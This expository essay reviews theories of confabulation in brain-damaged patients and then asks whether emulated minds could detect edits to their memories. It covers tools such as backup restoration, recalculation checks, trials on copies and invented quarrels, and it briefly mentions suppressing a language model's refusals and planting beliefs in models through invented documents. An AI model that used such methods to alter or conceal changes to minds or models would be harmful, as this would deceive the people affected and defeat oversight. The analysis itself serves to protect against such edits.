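The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients invent answers to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps out of embarrassment. The American psychiatric manual of 1994 still described it this way. Schnider and colleagues tested the idea by mixing 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Where is Premont?", with 15 ordinary ones. Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 fake questions, amnesic patients who did not act on confabulations answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. The differences were not statistically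 significant.

But only five spontaneous confabulators took this test. Judging from the published average, median and range, two of them answered seven and eight of the fake questions, while the other three answered one or none. Spontaneous confabulation therefore doesn't require filling gaps, though gap-filling may still contribute in some patients. Other researchers have observed that confabulations tend to be pleasant, and *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists the resulting proposal that patients' wishes bias what they recall. Such a bias might explain what a patient imagines, but not why he acts on it. Three theories try to explain that behavior more directly.

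#### A filter for present reality

According to Schnider (2003), a healthy brain suppresses memories that don't relate to the present, and does this before the person is conscious of their content. If this filter fails, an old memory feels as if it belongs to the present. The 58-year-old's memory of feeding her son would then have felt like something she had to do that morning.

His main evidence comes from a picture test that people take twice. In the first run they see 120 drawings for two seconds each. Eight of the drawings appear six times and the rest once, and people say whether they have already seen each one in this run. Any drawing that looks familiar must be a repeat, so the first run measures whether people can store and recognise something new. An hour later they see the same drawings, with a different eight repeating, and must report only repeats within the second run. Every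 drawing is now familiar, so people must tell whether the familiarity comes from a minute ago or from an hour ago.

Schnider and colleagues divided each person's false alarms by their correct detections in each run, and measured how much this ratio rose:

(false alarms in run 2 ÷ hits in run 2) − (false alarms in run 1 ÷ hits in run 1)

For example, someone with 30 hits in both runs whose false alarms rose from 3 to 18 would score 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than all ten of the other amnesic patients and all the healthy people. If scores were unrelated to confabulation, the five confabulators would have the top five scores among the 15 patients only about once in 3,000 times. The patients whom the clinicians had judged most severely affected had the highest scores.

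These false alarms show that the patients still had some memory of the drawings from the hour before, because otherwise they could not have mistaken them for repeats.

In a second study, patients took four runs separated by one, five and 30 minutes. Spontaneous confabulators detected about as many true repeats as other amnesic patients, but their false alarms rose from run to run while those of the other patients stayed close to normal. If the confabulators had confused the runs because newer impressions were too weak to compete with old ones, they should have detected fewer true repeats than the other patients.

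Electrical recordings from healthy people's brains suggest why patients' conviction is so hard to shake. When people correctly reject a drawing they know only from an earlier run, their brain response differs from the response to every other drawing after about 200 to 300 milliseconds. The signs of recognition and new learning come later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the brain classifies a thought as current or not before the person knows what the thought is, so patients never experience the failure as a decision they could reconsider. The timing fits this account but doesn't prove it, since the early signal could accompany this classification without causing it.

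He also proposes that the filter uses an evolutionarily old ability to learn that an expected reward will not come. Monkeys with damage to the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex keep responding to a signal long after the reward has stopped. A retired psychiatrist whom his team treated kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients who were never there. In one experiment, amnesic people had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those with reality confusion learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face.

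The picture test has limits, some of which Schnider points out. It can miss the problem in people who remember nothing from the first run. It also seems to predict confusion less well when researchers choose patients by a single cause, such as Alzheimer's disease, instead of matching them for severity of amnesia. The original groups were small, and most of the supporting studies come from Schnider's own team.

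#### Faulty searching and checking

Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch attribute confabulation to a failure of what they call strategic retrieval. Remembering often takes effort, because a person has to choose good cues, search with them, and judge whether what comes to mind answers the question. Damage to the lower frontal lobes would impair this judgement, so whatever came to mind first would seem right and the patient would be confident in it.

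Some evidence links confabulation to the general skills that such checking would need. In studies of patients with burst aneurysms and of a mixed group with brain damage, those who did worse on tests of planning and self-control confabulated more. Gilboa and his co-workers described confabulating patients who failed both the repeated picture test and a test of telling very similar items apart. Confusing the present with an hour ago can't fully explain the second failure.

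Schnider and colleagues found no difference in planning and self-control between their spontaneous confabulators and the other amnesic patients, although with only six confabulators they could have missed a moderate difference. Their later recordings also suggest that the two picture tests depend on different processes. Recognising that a drawing merely resembles an earlier one produced a brain signal at the same early moment as filtering, but with the opposite electrical polarity. Some patients may have both faults.

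A clinical trial fits the checking theory better. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that after about three weeks of treatment, patients confabulated less, expressed little certainty in the few false memories that remained, and were more aware of their poor memory. The researchers argue that damaged processes could not have recovered so fast, and that patients could still check their memories but were not doing so.

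#### Disturbed awareness of personal time

When hospital patients who confabulate are asked what they did yesterday, they often describe an ordinary day from their old life, such as going to work and having dinner at home. Gianfranco Dalla Barba explains this by distinguishing awareness of events as part of one's own past, present or future from impersonal knowledge of facts. He proposes that these patients still have the first kind of awareness but mistake a habit for a single event that happened on a particular day.

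La Corte, George and colleagues (2011), in *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation*, describe a patient, TA, who fits this pattern. He confabulated about his own past and future, where he was, and the date. His answers to general knowledge questions were normal, even those about the future of the world. Serra and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which some items appeared once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them only once, and other amnesic patients did not.

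Some confabulations are not habits. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, patients settle on the most plausible explanation of their situation. This addition lets their theory cover more cases but makes it harder to refute. Schnider considers their idea compatible with his filter, though he thinks the filter explains only the confabulations that come from reality confusion.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that patients can confabulate only if at least part of it survives, and cite a review by Gilboa and Moscovitch of 79 cases, none of which had hippocampal lesions. Schnider replies that even very extensive hippocampal damage doesn't protect against confabulation. One of his examples is a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched desperately for her files because she thought the court was expecting her. Dalla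 Barba and La Corte say the inflammation in that case was severe only on the left side.

### Storing a memory and judging it

According to all three theories, a patient's conviction comes from something that happens when a memory comes to mind. If they are right about that, memory storage and the sense that a memory is correct can each fail while the other still works.

Amnesic patients who don't confabulate are good evidence that memory storage can fail without producing false memories. The ten in Bern recalled as little after a delay as the six who acted on their false beliefs, but their false alarms in the second run of the picture test rose no more than those of healthy people. Patients who lose the hippocampus on both sides retain almost nothing new and typically don't confabulate either.

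Evidence for the opposite case, good storage with bad judgement, is weaker. The 62-year-old with the small stroke scored normally at recognising nonsense words and drawings, but in tests like these only about a minute passes between repetitions. She and the other five confabulators all failed to recall a word list after a longer delay, so none of them had a good memory in the everyday sense. Researchers have also questioned whether easy recognition tests measure the severity of amnesia.

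Recovery separates confabulation from amnesia more clearly. Schnider describes eight spontaneous confabulators whom his team followed over five years. Seven stopped confabulating and knew again where they were and what the date was, after a few weeks to about a year. Their scores on the repeated picture test returned to normal at the same time, and no other measure of memory or planning tracked their recovery as closely. The eighth, who had the most extensive damage, was still confabulating and failing the test after more than five years. Six of the eight remained amnesic, so at least five of the seven who recovered regained their judgement of what was real while their memory was still badly impaired.

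*Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations* takes the separation further by arguing that the experience of recollecting an event comes entirely from what the mind does at retrieval, not from the stored record. That would fit the source monitoring view that memories carry no label of their origin, but the evidence from the patients doesn't establish it. It shows that the judgement can go wrong when the stored material is real, which leaves open how much the stored material normally contributes.

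Confabulating patients also have much broader problems than a few false memories. They are wrong about the year, the building they are in and their own age, and the damage affects every thought that comes to mind. They are therefore an imperfect model of a mind with sound judgement and one altered memory.

### What other people notice

Nurses, doctors and relatives usually realise that a confabulating patient is wrong because they know the patient's age, job and medical history. The stories themselves are seldom strange. In one study that Dalla Barba and La Corte describe, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible. Their patient MG, while waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted to neurology. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend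 did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

They also compare two patients' accounts of how their illnesses began. One said she had a sore throat and couldn't swallow, so she stayed home from school and her mother called the doctor. The other said she woke up with a severe headache, started vomiting and couldn't keep her eyes open. Nothing in the wording shows which account is false. The false one came from the first patient, who was 67 and had Korsakoff syndrome. The second patient was 33 and had had meningitis.

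Confabulating patients often have the same evidence in front of them as their doctors. One of Schnider's patients in Bern believed he was in Bordeaux. He agreed that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" Schnider advises hospital staff not to keep correcting such patients. A woman who thought her grown son was still a baby accepted more easily that he had already been fed than that he was over 30. Another patient, a tax accountant, once walked out of the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting. Staff found it easier to persuade him that his meetings had been postponed than that he was in the hospital because of a brain injury.

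## The step from people to emulated minds

Confabulating patients have nurses and relatives who can tell that the patients are wrong. An emulated mind might have only the operator of the computer it runs on, and the operator might be the person changing its memories. Several writers on brain emulation have described this power, mostly while asking how people ought to treat emulated minds.

### What writers on emulation say about editing

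Sandberg wrote in 2014 that an emulation's mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system" running them, in a passage that Chomanski quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022). The only example of an undetectable violation in that passage is illicit copying, which doesn't change the emulation's own memories. Chomanski also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the manager of a simulated mind to a god. The manager could adjust the mind's psychological parameters directly, or change its past by going back to a saved state.

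Chomanski asks whether it would be right to create minds that depend so heavily on others. He imagines a device that someone could hide in a person's body and use to change their personality, intelligence and moods by remote control. He argues that giving one person such power over another is wrong if we can expect the holder to abuse it. He assumes that the device stays hidden, so the example is not evidence about whether the victim would notice.

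The workshop behind the 2008 roadmap avoided ethics and personal identity, but Sandberg and Bostrom describe the software that would surround an emulation. It would collect diagnostic information and provide backups, error detection and encryption, and it could serve the emulated mind, outside experimenters or both. It could therefore protect the mind's memories or expose them, depending on who controlled it.

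Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, consider attacks by outsiders, such as a virus that tortures an emulated person until someone pays a ransom. They also expect outsiders to find it comparatively easy to read an emulation's memories. The changes to memories they discuss are accidental. Software that traces the connections in a scanned brain will miss some, which could distort memories or leave the emulation with amnesia for parts of its earlier life.

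*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) ties the risks of brain emulation to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Gizmodo warns that an emulated human without legal rights could be subject to "destructive editing".

These writers explain how someone could reach an emulation's memories and why that would matter. Whether the emulation would notice is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from psychology. The argument that joins the two is a reconstruction:

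1. People usually fail to notice, without a hint, that one of their memories has changed.
2. A faithful emulation would check its memories in the same way as the original person, so it would fail about as often.
3. Someone with access to the emulation's stored state could alter a memory at least as convincingly as an interviewer can.

If all three are true, an emulated mind could not rely on introspection alone to reveal a memory edit, though it might still notice some edits. Showing that it could never tell would require evidence for every kind of edit, and the experiments cover only a few kinds.

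### Which memories the experiments cover

Researchers have mostly tried to change memories that people had little reason to care about.

| | Minor | Important to the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent** | A road sign, a stranger's hair colour, a choice between two photographs | Hardly tested |
| **From childhood** | Getting lost in a shop | A crime in early adolescence, a serious animal attack |

The invented crimes show that suggestion can sometimes create false memories of important events, but it took three high-pressure interviews and probably worked on fewer than a third of the participants. None of the experiments described so far tried to convince people that they had married last spring or had never had a brother. Such an experiment would be hard to justify, so this gap in the evidence will probably remain.

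People would probably notice more often if the memory were important and recent. Misinformation works better when the original memory is weak and the false detail is not blatant. Most of Bücken's participants resisted a false claim about their childhood, and adults know far more about last year than about being five. Nobody knows how much more often people would notice, so we should not assume that the high failure rates for shop visits and road signs also apply to memories of a marriage.

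Frequently recalled memories seem safer, but researchers have hardly tested them either. Murphy's team, for example, asked relatives to avoid stories that the family often told. The best evidence comes from the Challenger students, many of whom had presumably told their story several times, yet did not notice it changing. They still remembered that the shuttle had exploded, so this evidence concerns only the circumstances around a central fact. William Hirst's participants tended to repeat their errors, so once a memory has changed, frequent recall may only make the changed version more familiar.

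Almost all of these experiments add or replace something in memory. Hardly any remove a memory that a person would expect to have, so the evidence about deletion comes mostly from everyday life, where people accept their own forgetting.

An emulated mind would have even more innocent explanations for a memory gap than a person does. Sandberg and Bostrom expect scanning to miss whatever the brain holds only as ongoing activity, so an emulation would probably start with amnesia for the time just before the scan. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes an emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup, without the memories it formed after the backup was made. Tracing software can also miss connections. An emulation could therefore attribute a missing week to the scan, the software or a restored backup as readily as to an editor.

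An emulated mind would at least know that someone could edit it. That knowledge resembles the general warnings and training that experimenters have given people, which helped those who had been pressured by an interviewer but not those who thought they were relying on their own earlier statements. A directly edited memory would be more like the second case.

### Whether an emulation would check its memories as a person does

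By definition, a perfect emulation would judge its memories as the original person did, but real emulations would be faithful only to a degree. Sandberg and Bostrom count a copy as an emulation of an individual if its activity is more similar to that of the person's brain than to that of any other, and it "retains most memories and skills". A copy could meet that standard and still trust its memories either more or less than the original person did.

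Linssen and Koene propose measuring an emulation's fidelity with a large set of tests. Some compare the simulated neurons' firing patterns with recorded ones. Others are ordinary psychological tests, including tests of whether the emulation can retrieve specific personal memories. The aim is to match the original, faults included, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. By the same reasoning, an emulation of a suggestible person should be suggestible.

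Asking an emulation to recall true events would not show whether it can reject false ones. Patients with brain damage can lose the ability to store memories without losing the ability to judge them, or the reverse. A better test would put the person through a misinformation experiment before the scan and give the emulation a similar one afterwards. The person would have to go first because the scanning method that Sandberg and Bostrom consider most likely involves cutting the brain into thin slices.

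Simplified emulations might differ from people in ways that matter for memory. The roadmap suggests that engineers could leave out the growth of new neurons if an emulation only had to run for a few days and did not need long-term memory consolidation. Such an emulation might remember its old life well but store new events badly. Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations could develop mental disorders that do not exist in nature. Neither point shows whether these emulations would be better or worse than people at catching a false memory.

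There is also a philosophical objection, which Chomanski attributes to Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware. If so, a simulation that copied only the pattern of brain activity might have no experiences. But it would still report false memories and act on them, which is all the argument about editing requires.

#### Adding a better check

Engineers could give an emulation a check that people lack. The simplest would be a fingerprint, a short number computed from the stored data that changes if any of the data changes. This works for a document or a stored backup, because neither should change. A running emulation changes constantly as it learns, so a changed fingerprint would not show that anyone had interfered.

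A stricter check would recalculate the system's present state using the rule that makes it an emulation. If its state always changes by *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), then anyone who has an earlier state *x*, a record of every input *I* since, and a record of the random numbers used to imitate noise can calculate what the present state should be. Any difference between that result and the actual state must come from a computing error or outside interference. For example, if an editor weakened some connections on Tuesday, a recalculation from Monday's backup would give their original strengths.

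Recalculating a year of an emulated mind's activity would take another year on an equally fast computer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a single snapshot of a human brain, at the level of individual neurons and connections, would take about 8,000 terabytes of storage. Recalculation would reveal only edits made after the first snapshot.

The emulated person would learn the result from a message rather than by introspection. The message could perhaps be a warning light in their field of view, since the roadmap describes adding sights and sounds through a simulated body as relatively easy. They would have to trust whoever controlled the light. An editor with access to the same computer might be able to switch it off.

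#### Weakening the check

An editor could also interfere with the emulation's judgement. Researchers have already suppressed a language model's refusals and so changed how readily it reports injected concepts. Linssen and Koene say it would be easy to replace all the neurons of one type in an emulation with a different variant, even in one brain region at a time.

Other people would probably notice crude interference of this kind, because an emulation as confused as a confabulating patient would seem ill to anyone who knew it. An editor who wanted to hide one change would do better to leave the emulation's judgement intact and give the false memory the vividness and detail that people take as signs of a real one.

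### Direct rewriting compared with suggestion

The third premise, that an editor could do at least as well as an interviewer, is easy to defend. Someone who can reach an emulation's stored state can presumably also talk to it, and so can use any method that interviewers use. It is harder to say how much direct access to the stored state adds.

People misled by interviewers supply many of the details of their false memories themselves. The Irish participant who came to remember running down the stairs into Penneys set the scene in a real town and gave the old woman a navy skirt, so the interviewer did not have to work out which details would suit that person's past. An editor writing the same scene directly would have to supply the stairs, the shop and the mother's absence, and encode them all as connections between neurons. If the editor chose a shop that had not yet opened when the person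 was five, the memory would contain an error that the participant might have avoided.

The editor would also have to know which connections to change, and an operator can run an emulation without knowing that. Sandberg and Bostrom note that signals sent directly into the simulated brain would have to make sense as neural signals. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that researchers cannot yet generally decode the meaning of neural firing, which is hard to reconcile with their expectation that outsiders could easily read an emulation's memories. An operator could copy or delete a whole mind without this understanding, but would need a great deal of it to change the memory of one afternoon.

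Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist from the start. If they are right, scanning first might also protect early emulations from precise editing for a while.

The little evidence on inserting content directly gives no reason to assume that it is easier than persuasion. The mouse experiments worked by supplying false input, and invented documents changed language models' beliefs better than rewriting their weights did. However, mice and language models are poor stand-ins for a human brain, and both techniques may improve.

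Direct rewriting has one clear advantage. People are most likely to catch a false detail when they first read or hear it, and direct rewriting skips that step.

#### Going back to a backup

An operator can edit an emulation's memory without understanding the brain by discarding its present state and restarting it from yesterday's backup. The emulation then has exactly the state it had yesterday. With the same input it would have the same thoughts, apart from noise, so if it suspected nothing yesterday it would suspect nothing now. Introspection cannot detect the edit, because the restored state is identical to yesterday's. This follows from the definition of an emulation and doesn't depend on psychological findings about people.

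The same reasoning applies to any edit that leaves the emulation in a state it could have reached by living an ordinary life. Nothing in that state would distinguish the edited mind from one that really had that past. Finding one is hard because the number of wrong states is enormous, but a backup is already known to be such a state.

Only new input could reveal the change, such as a clock showing the wrong date or a letter about a conversation the emulation doesn't remember. If the emulation lives in a simulated environment, the operator controls that input too. Sandberg and Bostrom define a convincing environment as one that the emulated being would find hard or impossible to distinguish from reality, and they think it doesn't need to be perfect. They cite research in which people accepted a 20% change in the length of objects they weren't paying direct attention to.

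However, restoring a backup to remove a remark made a month ago would also remove everything else from that month. The operator could rerun the month from the backup with a different remark, but the emulated person might then behave differently. If she accepted an invitation she had declined the first time, the operator would have to simulate the party and adapt every later conversation to what she now said. This might be possible in a small, fully simulated world but hopeless for someone who writes to friends outside it.

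The missing time would also have to go unnoticed. Linssen and Koene say an emulation could run much faster than a biological brain with enough computing power, so it might live through a month in an hour. But according to the roadmap, early emulations would more likely run slower than real time. There would also be no backups from before the scan, so this method could not alter memories of childhood, the period that most of the experiments on invented events concern.

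#### Practising on copies

An editor could also copy an emulated mind and practise on the copies. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of emulated people, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives repeated copying as one reason they might become powerful. An interviewer has to guess which wording will work on a person, but an editor could give each copy a different version of a false memory, question them all, and use the version that none of them doubted. Sandberg and Bostrom note that researchers could replay the same recorded sensations to different variants of an emulation and compare them, which would make these tests unusually exact.

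How much it would help to retry on copies depends on why suggestion usually fails. In the Irish study, 14% of participants said they remembered getting lost. If each person had an independent 14% chance of reporting the memory on each attempt, an editor who tried the procedure on 20 copies of one person would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.86²⁰). But the 14% may instead be people who are easily persuaded, while the others, and all 20 copies of any of them, would resist every time. The study put each participant through the procedure only once, so it can't show which explanation is nearer the truth.

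Copies would also let an editor estimate the risk of discovery. Suppose 10 copies receive an edit and none becomes suspicious. At the 95% confidence level, the true chance of suspicion could still be as high as 26%. With 100 copies the limit falls to about 3%, and with 1,000 to about 0.3%. If the editor tried many versions of the edit and kept the best, some of that version's success would be luck, so it would need testing on fresh copies. The estimate would also apply only to the situations the editor thought of, which might not include an unexpected meeting with an old neighbour.

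The editor might also want to hide the suggestion. Someone who remembers the interviewer and the booklet can work out where an image of getting lost came from. Restoring a backup from before the interviews would erase the memory of them, but also the false memory they produced. To erase only the memory of the interviews, the editor would have to find and change particular traces, which using suggestion was supposed to avoid. Waiting for the emulation to forget the interviews would be easier but less certain.

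### One remark or a whole friendship

The number of other memories an edit touches may matter more than the technique. Suppose Lena, an emulated woman, has been friends with Tom for twelve years. At dinner last year, Tom said her brother's restaurant would fail. One editor wants her to remember him saying it would do well. Another wants her to have no memory of Tom.

| What is linked | Changing the remark | Removing the friendship |
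|---|---|---|
| The events | One exchange at one dinner | Every meeting, call and message in twelve years |
| Feelings | Her annoyance that evening | Trust, affection, old grievances |
| Retellings | Telling her brother about it | Every conversation in which Tom's name came up |
| Other people | Whoever else was at the table | His wife, shared friends, her parents |
| Decisions | Not inviting Tom to the restaurant's opening | Moving to Leeds, taking a job he recommended |
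| Skills and knowledge | None | Climbing, which he taught her |
| Time | No gap | Holidays and weekends with nobody in them |

Even the remark involves more than one memory. If the editor changes only Tom's words, turning them into a compliment, Lena will still remember being annoyed and complaining to her brother. She might become suspicious, or decide that Tom was being sarcastic. To be safe, the editor would also have to change her memories of the annoyance, the conversation with her brother and her reason for not inviting Tom to the opening. If she never mentioned the remark and has forgotten the rest of the evening, changing the words may be enough.

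Removing the friendship would leave traces throughout Lena's memory. She would know how to climb without knowing who taught her, and she would remember a holiday in Lisbon but not who was driving the car. Many of the memories that involve Tom also involve her parents or her job, so the editor could not just delete them all and would have to invent consistent replacements.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the difficulty grows. Suppose the remark has 4 linked memories and the friendship has 600, and the editor overlooks 5% of each set. Suppose also that each overlooked memory has a fixed, independent chance of making Lena suspicious.

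| Chance that an overlooked memory raises suspicion | Remark goes unnoticed | Friendship's removal goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | 74% |

The 5% is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, the chance that none of the 600 linked memories gives the edit away. Each has a 0.005 chance of doing so, which is 0.05 times 0.1. The answer for the friendship depends almost entirely on how often a misfit makes people suspicious, and human evidence suggests that a single misfit often doesn't. People handed the wrong photograph gave reasons for choosing it, and HW decided that his own children must be adopted.

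Lena would have more than one misfit, though. Thirty overlooked memories that all lacked the same companion might raise suspicion together even if none would alone, so the calculation could make the removal look safer than it would be. The experiments don't include anything comparable. Confabulating patients keep their beliefs despite meeting contradictions all day, but unlike Lena, they have damaged judgement.

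An editor could end the friendship without erasing it from Lena's memory, by adding a memory of one bitter quarrel. The twelve years of true memories would not contradict the quarrel, because friends do fall out. The editor could also turn the remark about the restaurant into an insult. If a false belief about a food can change what people intend to eat, an invented quarrel could plausibly change whom Lena intends to see. The difficulty of erasing a friendship therefore does little to protect it from small edits.

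Another option would be to change her feelings towards Tom, much as Redondo's team changed how mice felt about a place. She would notice only that she no longer looked forward to seeing him, which also happens in friendships without any editing.

The invented quarrel would be easier to detect than the change of feeling. It is recent and important, so Lena would expect to remember the days around it. Tom would also know that it never happened, and he might phone her and tell her so.

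### Records, other people and earlier copies

People who discover that a memory is false often have outside help, as Piaget did when he learned the truth from his nanny. Such help depends on certain conditions, and an editor could remove some of them.

Written records reveal memory changes that people miss, as the Challenger students' own handwritten accounts did. But a mismatch doesn't show tampering, and nobody had tampered with those students' memories. If Lena's diary didn't match her memory, forgetting would usually be a better explanation than tampering, unless the diary described something she could hardly have forgotten, such as a twelve-year friendship.

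The fidelity tests could provide a record of this kind. Linssen and Koene suggest running the tests straight after the upload, because they expect an emulated person's personality, desires and goals to change as the person adjusts to life without a biological body. A list of personal memories, drawn up then, could later show that one was missing. It would be a weaker guide to changes in feeling, because those might be part of the adjustment.

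Other people can help check a memory if they were there. Murphy's mock jurors, who had not been there, mostly believed the invented story. Witnesses can also be the source of the error, as Piaget's nanny was. Tom could tell Lena that they had never quarrelled. But if he were an emulation on the same computer as Lena, an editor could give him a memory of the quarrel too, and their agreement would reassure her without being evidence that the quarrel happened.

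An earlier copy of Lena could be a better witness than a diary, because someone could start it and ask about Tom, including about things she never thought to write down. People have no such copies, so the closest evidence is the research on written accounts, which suggests that some differences between the two Lenas would be normal. The copy would not help if someone made the edit before the backup or also edited the backup.

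Lena would also have to accept the result of the check. If she reacted like most participants in the mall replication when they were corrected, she would stop believing the quarrel had happened, but she might still picture Tom shouting at her. If the editor had also damaged her judgement, she might reject good evidence, as confabulating patients do.

These checks work only if someone other than the editor controls them. Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something that only the other can provide and the other is free to withhold it. He treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so a person becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent providers grows. By the same reasoning, Lena would be safer if a friend, a bank and a second computing company each kept copies of her records,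 because an editor would have to reach all three. The protection would be weaker if all three used software with the same security flaw.

Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a single central one for protecting emulated minds. Linssen and Koene point out that competition might not be enough, because an emulation designed for one company's hardware might be unable to move to another company's. They suggest the law could give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on. Lena might then control access to her memories, unless someone broke in.

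Lena would still need to know that the records existed and have a reason to consult them. Most of the Challenger students forgot filling out their first questionnaire, though no one had tried to make them forget. An editor who could not reach Lena's diary might only need to remove her memory of keeping one.
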